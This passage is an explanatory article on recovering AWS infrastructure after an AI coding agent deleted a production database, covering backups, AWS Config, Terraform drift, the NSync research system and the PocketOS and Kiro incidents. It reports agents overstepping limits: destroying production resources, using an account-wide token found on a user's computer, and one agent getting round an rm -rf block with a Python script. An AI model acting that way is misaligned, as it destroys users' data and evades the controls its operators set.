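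Other customers shouldn't count on the same help. A commenter on dsr12's Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), who claimed to have worked at AWS for many years, wrote that AWS could almost never recover deleted customer data. Customers who delete data want to be sure that it is gone. The commenter suspected that support had found the final snapshot that RDS makes by default when someone deletes a database. That is possible, but the customer should normally be able to see a final snapshot, and Grigorev found none. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Grigorev's conclusion that AWS keeps a copy after deletion is also based on a single recovery.

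### Backups that outlive the database

Automated snapshots are useful for recovering from a failed disk or a bad update, but here they were deleted along with the database. Grigorev now exports the latest backup every night to files in S3, outside Terraform, so that deleting the database no longer deletes every copy of its contents.

He also set up a nightly test in which a program creates a new database from that night's backup. It starts at about 3 AM and takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program runs a simple query to check that the database works, then stops the database so that Grigorev pays only for storage. The previous day's copy is then deleted. If production fails, he can start a recent working copy.

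To make deletion harder, Grigorev turned on AWS's deletion protection for the database and added a Terraform setting that prevents its destruction. An agent with enough permissions could remove both. In the Rootly interview, he recalls a post about another coding agent, Codex, which was blocked from running `rm -rf` and wrote a Python script to delete the files instead. He concludes that an agent shouldn't have access to production at all. He still keeps both projects in one AWS account, though, because separate accounts seem like too much work for one person.

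The Terraform state is now in S3, so it no longer depends on which computer Grigorev uses. Shortly after the incident, he also wrote that agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. He reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

### What AWS Config could have supplied

Grigorev's two accounts don't mention AWS Config, but suppose it had been continuously recording every supported resource type in the platform's Region for several months before February 26.

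| Deleted resource | What AWS Config could have supplied | What would still have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Private network and its subnets | Address ranges and routes | The old IDs, which AWS doesn't reuse |
| Bastion host | Size, machine image, security groups | Files on its disk |
| Container cluster and its services | Which containers to run, and with how much memory | The software in the containers |
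| Load balancers | Ports, default destinations and groups of servers | Rules for routing particular requests |
| Database server | Database engine, size and network settings | The password, custom parameters and every row |
| Database snapshots | A description at most | The data in them |

AWS's list from May 2026, three months after the incident, includes the main resource types in the table. For load balancers the dates matter.

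AWS (2022) added listeners, each of which accepts requests on one port, in June 2022. AWS added target groups, the groups of servers behind a load balancer, only three months before Grigorev's incident. It didn't add listener rules until September 2026, about six months after the incident. These rules can send requests to different target groups, for example based on the address a visitor typed.

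A hypothetical example shows why this gap could matter. A load balancer receives requests for `courses.example.com` and `dev.courses.example.com`. One listener rule sends requests for the first address to the production servers, and another sends requests for the second to the development servers. An engineer using AWS Config's records in February 2026 could recreate the load balancer, its listener and both target groups, but not the two rules. If the engineer guessed the rules wrongly, students would submit their homework to the development database.

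A load balancer that serves only one application may not need such rules, because the listener's own record includes a default destination. Grigorev had several load balancers, and it isn't clear whether any of them used rules.

DNS records could have been another gap, because AWS Config doesn't track them individually. According to Rootly, Grigorev's Terraform project included DNS records, although he doesn't list them among the losses. If `terraform destroy` had deleted any, only the code or the old state file could have supplied them.

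If the same Terraform project had also declared the AWS Config recorder, `terraform destroy` would have deleted the recorder along with everything else, but the configuration items already recorded would have survived.

The database was the largest loss, and the one AWS Config would have helped least to recover. Grigorev could have used its record to create a database server of the right size on the right network, but he created an empty database with Terraform anyway while waiting for AWS. Even a complete configuration history would have left him at the same point, with no rows in `courses_answer`. AWS Config cannot be set to record students' answers, because it reads settings through control plane APIs and the answers enter the database through the data plane.

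### When code differs from the before-state

A configuration history might seem unnecessary if infrastructure as code already describes every resource, and Grigorev's recovery supports this view. He ran the platform alone, knew its Terraform code well and had declared all the main parts there. For the network and servers, AWS Config would mostly have repeated the code.

Even so, the code on February 26 didn't exactly match the before-state, because it already included resources for the second website that Terraform hadn't finished creating. A team that keeps its code in version control can go back to the commit it last deployed. This works only if all changes were made through the code, and often some weren't.

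Yang and colleagues interviewed a major cloud provider about why engineers make changes outside Terraform. During an outage, engineers use whatever tool is fastest. When tuning performance, they try several values in a console because deploying code for every trial is slow. While debugging, they turn on extra logging or create temporary dashboards. If nobody updates the code afterwards, the infrastructure drifts from it.

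Suppose an engineer at another company raises an application's memory from 1 GB to 4 GB in the AWS console during an outage in January. Nobody updates the Terraform code. In February an agent deletes the application, and the company rebuilds it from the code with 1 GB. It starts normally but fails when many people use it.

Before the deletion, `terraform plan` could have revealed the difference, because Terraform compares the code with the live resources it manages. The deletion left no live application to compare. AWS Config would still have the 4 GB setting in the last item it recorded before the agent's work.

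The old state file is a third record. Running `terraform destroy` removes the deleted resources from the state file it uses, but an earlier copy still contains their attributes. Grigorev had moved his state file between computers in an archive, so the archive or the old computer probably still held an earlier copy. Its values would date from the last time Terraform read the cloud resources and saved the results to that file.

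| Before the deletion | In the code? | In an old state file? | In AWS Config? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting changed through Terraform | Yes | Yes | Yes, for supported types |
| Setting changed by hand | No | Only if Terraform saved a later reading | Yes, for supported types |
| Resource created by hand | No | No | Yes, for supported types |
| Database rows | No | No | No |

A resource that was never in the code often survives `terraform destroy`, because it isn't in the state file. An agent that deletes resources with AWS's command-line tool, as Grigorev's agent was doing earlier that evening, can still delete it. Some things outside the code also disappear when Terraform destroys the resource that contains them, such as a firewall rule that an engineer added by hand to a security group Terraform manages.

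### NSync: bringing changes back into the code

A team can avoid much of this problem by keeping its code up to date. Updating it by hand is slow because someone has to find each change and work out where it belongs in the code. Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan and AWS built NSync, a system that uses AI agents to make these updates.

NSync starts from the audit log, because Terraform, the console and scripts all change resources through the same APIs. It works in four steps:

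1. It discards calls that only read information, along with failed attempts that someone later repeated successfully.
2. A language model labels each remaining call as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment, and identifies the resource.
3. NSync reduces the calls to their lasting effect. If someone attached a disk and then detached it, for example, the two calls cancel out.
4. An agent edits the Terraform code and checks the result with read-only tools, repeating this until no drift remains.

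The first step makes the log much shorter. In the largest project tested, which had 1,930 resources, a typical log contained more than 3,700 calls, and about eight of them changed anything. NSync also saves notes from successful runs, such as a project's naming conventions, for later runs.

The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift that they created from five public Terraform projects, many of them based on AWS's instructions for routine maintenance. To give each case a known right answer, they wrote a changed version of the code and deployed it to AWS from a separate folder. NSync received only the original code and the CloudTrail log, and had to produce code that matched the changed infrastructure. The researchers counted an answer as correct if `terraform plan` then found nothing to change, apart from registering resources that were new to Terraform.

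They compared NSync with a plain agent that had file-editing tools and a command line. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

| Measurement | Plain agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| At least one correct answer in three attempts | 71% | 97% |
| Average tokens per case | 690,000 | 470,000 |

The most useful tool was a short report listing only the resources that differ from the code. On one project, NSync's success rate over three attempts fell from 98% to 60% without it. The plain agent relied on the full output of `terraform plan`, which treats the code as correct and proposes to undo everything else. The agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the old code. On a live system, that would have reversed the changes it was supposed to preserve.

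For a team that wants to use such a system, the 80% figure is more relevant than the 97%. The researchers could tell which of three answers was right because they had the changed code to compare them with. A team has no correct version to compare with, so an engineer has to review each edit. Retries also help less than they would if each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success. In that case, at least one of three would be right 99% of the time. The 97% result suggests that some cases are consistently harder.

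The test was also cleaner than real work because the researchers made the changes with Terraform instead of the console or scripts. However, newer models may well do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

NSync treats every change it finds as one to keep. That suits an engineer's emergency fix, but not an agent's mistake. If an agent deleted production servers with AWS's command-line tool, NSync would remove them from the code too the next time it ran. It would also drop the servers' earlier updates from its summary of the log, because only the deletion has a lasting effect. The old code would remain in version control, if the team uses it. NSync could help in a case like Grigorev's only if it ran regularly before the deletion and a person approved its edits. AWS Config keeps earlier versions whether or not a change is legitimate, so nobody has to decide that in advance.

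### PocketOS and AWS Cost Explorer

Two months after Grigorev's loss, an agent deleted production data at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026, and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that worked for the whole Railway account. Deleting the volume took only one API call, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's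 ID.

The volume's backups seemed to have been deleted with it, and PocketOS initially lost three months of reservations. Railway also keeps separate backups at another site in case a data centre fails, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane announced the recovery on April 27. As in Grigorev's case, the customer needed the provider's help to restore the data. A configuration record could at best have described an empty replacement volume.

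Railway's website already allowed customers to undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. The NICTA system also postpones deletions, but here Railway itself enforces the delay, so an agent can't avoid it by using a different program.

The third case, from December 2025, is disputed. AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, stopped working in one Region. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places the outage in mainland China in mid-December. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to WIXX's summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

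Amazon called the interruption brief and attributed it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

The two explanations partly concern different questions, because a badly configured role can explain why a tool was able to delete an environment but not why it chose to. Amazon's statement doesn't address Kiro's reported decision or describe how engineers restored the service, so the case doesn't show whether a configuration history helped.

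Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. Grigorev works alone, so he reviews each Terraform plan himself before running it.
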